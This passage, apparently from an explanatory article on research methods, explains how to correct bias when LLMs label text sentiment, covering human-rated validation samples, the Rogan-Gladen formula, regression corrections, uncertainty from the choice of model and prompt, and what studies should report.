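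Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 text-labelling tasks from social science. Its estimates had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. They caution that the method is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels. It also can't correct the labels of individual texts, so it can't help a company find particular angry customers.

Confidence-driven inference, a related method that Baumann and colleagues also tested, automatically chooses which texts people should label. The judge reports its confidence in each label, a second model uses this to predict where the judge is likely to be wrong, and people label more of those texts. The judge's confidence in its labels may also be useful in the correction. If the researcher keeps only the top label, a text that the judge rates 55% likely to be positive and one it rates 99% likely are both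 recorded as "positive". *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full set of probabilities can substantially change the precision of the corrected estimate.

### Correcting with known error rates

A researcher who has only labels can also work backwards from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

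true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, and it labels 58% of all reviews positive, the true share of positive reviews is (0.58 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or 60%. The human-rated sample doesn't need the same mix of positive and negative texts as the study, so people can rate equal numbers of each, which helps when negative texts are rare.

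The formula fails if the researcher applies the same error rates to groups whose error rates differ. In the earlier example of a false gap, the true share of positive texts was 50% in both groups, but a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in the other reported 50% and 45%. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.9 gives 50% and 44%, which widens the false gap. Using the correct sensitivity for each group returns both shares to 50%. Error rates from an earlier study are also risky to use, because the new study may have more texts close to the cut-off.

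Dividing by a number below 1 also magnifies sampling error. GPT-4o's labels for film-review extracts gave a divisor of about 0.6, which would raise the standard error of the corrected share by about two-thirds even if the researcher knew the error rates exactly. Estimating those rates from a small sample adds more uncertainty.

### Correcting a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024, revised December 2025) extend the correction to regressions in *Large Language Models*, a framework for economists. They distinguish between using text to predict an outcome, such as a share price, and measuring something the text expresses. Prediction mainly requires that the model's training data not include the test cases. For measurement, they argue that researchers need a validation sample, their term for a human-rated sample.

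Suppose sentiment is the outcome and the researcher regresses it on the condition, the length of the review and the customer's age. Each coefficient then has a simple error:

coefficient from the judge's scores = coefficient from human scores + coefficient from regressing the judge's errors on the same variables

The researcher estimates the last term from the human-rated sample and subtracts it. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign, but the text and derivation require subtraction.) For the hotel, regressing the judge's errors on the condition gives 0.13, the sum of a differential error of 0.15 and a compression effect of −0.02. Subtracting 0.13 from 0.33 leaves 0.20. When sentiment is the explanatory variable, attenuation makes a different correction necessary.

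Ludwig and colleagues' case for a validation sample includes a test on sentiment. Five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, labelled headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral news for a company. The researchers then regressed the company's share returns on the labels. For positive headlines and returns over ten days, the middle 90% of the coefficients ran from −1.58 to 1.19, so the choice of model and prompt could change the direction of the result. Some of this instability may come from the regression, which also included each model's rating of how important the news was and the interaction between that rating and the label. Models may use the importance scale differently even when they agree on sentiment.

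With a correction, every model and prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity, the coefficient that human ratings of all the texts would have given. A researcher therefore has less room to manufacture a result by trying many prompts. They could still report the most favorable of several corrected estimates, but those estimates would differ only through sampling error.

Ludwig and colleagues also consider studies that define sentiment as whatever a certain model returns. This makes the judge correct by definition, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when the next model returns something different. They suggest comparing the model's output with people's judgments to work out what the concept means.

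### How well the corrections work

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had already sorted by policy topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts about its sponsor and origin. A 95% confidence interval should contain the right answer 95% of the time. Without correction, the intervals typically contained it between 78% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and less than 40% of the time for some combinations of topic, variable and prompt. With correction, they typically contained it about 93% of the time for every model. The corrected estimates also had smaller errors on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, and results were similar with only 125 human labels.

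Baumann and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion after testing 21 ways of using human labels across their 37 tasks. Some methods replaced the model's labels with human ones wherever people had labelled a text. These still produced false positives for 30% to 40% of the hypotheses without a real difference. In the hotel example, this approach would remove only 4% of the differential error, because it would replace only 4% of the judge's scores. Using 100 human labels without the model reduced false positives to about 10%.

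Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to the intended level, but they raised the share of real differences that the analysis missed by as much as 60 percentage points. The hotel example shows how this trade-off arises. Here is how often each analysis would find a statistically significant effect:

| Analysis | No true effect, differential error of 0.15 | True effect of 0.2, no differential error |
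|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,200 reviews per condition | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 200 human-rated reviews per condition | 5% | 20% |
| Corrected, judge correlates 0.97 | 5% | 95% |
| Corrected, judge correlates 0.67 | 5% | 31% |

The uncorrected analysis rarely misses an effect because it treats 5,200 judge scores as if they were human ones. Correction removes this false precision, and the precision that remains depends on the quality of the judge and the size of the human-rated sample. The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Ludwig and colleagues found that correction was more precise than using the human labels alone, while the 60 points in Baumann and colleagues' study compare correction with uncorrected analyses. Baumann and colleagues also counted a miss whenever an analysis failed to find an effect that was significant in the full set of human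 labels. Some of those sets had nearly 10,000 texts, and a few hundred labels with a weak judge can't match their precision.

When false positives are the main concern, Baumann and colleagues recommend relying on human labels alone. That is sensible for tasks models do badly, but for a sentiment judge with a correlation near 0.97 on the study's own texts, correction keeps false positives as rare as with human labels alone and misses far fewer real effects. However, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that researchers knew little about when these methods help in samples of realistic size. The usual formulas for standard errors also assume large samples, so results from a few dozen human ratings deserve extra caution.

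Correcting a judge with human ratings cannot remove the errors in those ratings. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that higher agreement with imperfect human labels may not bring a model closer to the truth. If raters know which hotel reviews came after the renovation and score them generously, the corrected estimate will include that bias. Raters should therefore not be told which condition a text belongs to, although the text will sometimes reveal it.

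### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

A study without human ratings has another source of uncertainty that its confidence intervals usually omit. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the model and prompt as part of the sample, since another researcher could reasonably have chosen different ones. Leaving out the interactions between them, the uncertainty in an average score is:

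variance of the average = variance between texts ÷ number of texts + variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts + variance between models ÷ number of models

Collecting more texts shrinks only the first term, so the interval narrows around the answer that one model and prompt would give.

Messing showed this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that three models had compared using five prompts. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of model and prompt. With 2,000 pairs, 95% intervals based on a single combination contained that average only 78% of the time, a lower rate than with 100 pairs. Intervals that allowed for the choice of model and prompt contained it at least 95% of the time.

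Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results allow a rough estimate of how much uncertainty the choice of judge design adds to sentiment scores. Two of their judge designs differed in bias by 0.09 points on average, which implies a standard deviation between designs of about 0.08. The average of 5,200 reviews has a standard error of 0.02 if the researcher ignores the choice of design, and about 0.08 if the researcher accounts for it. Most of this extra uncertainty cancels in a comparison between two conditions. The rest comes from differences between designs in their differential error, and the published results don't show how large those differences are.

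Averaging over several models reduces the uncertainty. When three models rated 141 chatbot responses for safety, differences between the models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and differences between prompts for less than 0.5%. Using three models and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many runs. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions took 120 times as many runs and reduced the error by only another 5%. A few extra runs therefore help more if they use different models than if they repeat the same one.

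Averaging can also improve accuracy. When the models rated the chatbot answers from 1 to 5, averaging over models and prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. But as Messing acknowledges, the method can't show whether the scores are right, because it measures only their consistency. Only human ratings from both conditions can reveal a differential error that all the models share.

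### What a study should report

Calderon and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues both give reporting advice. Combined with what the corrections require, it suggests that a study using a sentiment judge should report:

- the exact model, prompt and scale, and every other combination the researchers tried
- who the human raters were, what instructions they had, how reliable their ratings were, and whether they knew the condition or saw the judge's scores
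- how the researchers selected the human-rated sample, and how many texts it contains from each condition
- the signed bias, both standard deviations and the correlation, separately for each condition
- the allowance and the result of any replacement test, with the reason for choosing that allowance
- the main finding from human ratings alone, from the judge alone and after correction, each with a confidence interval
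- how much the finding changes with at least one model from another company
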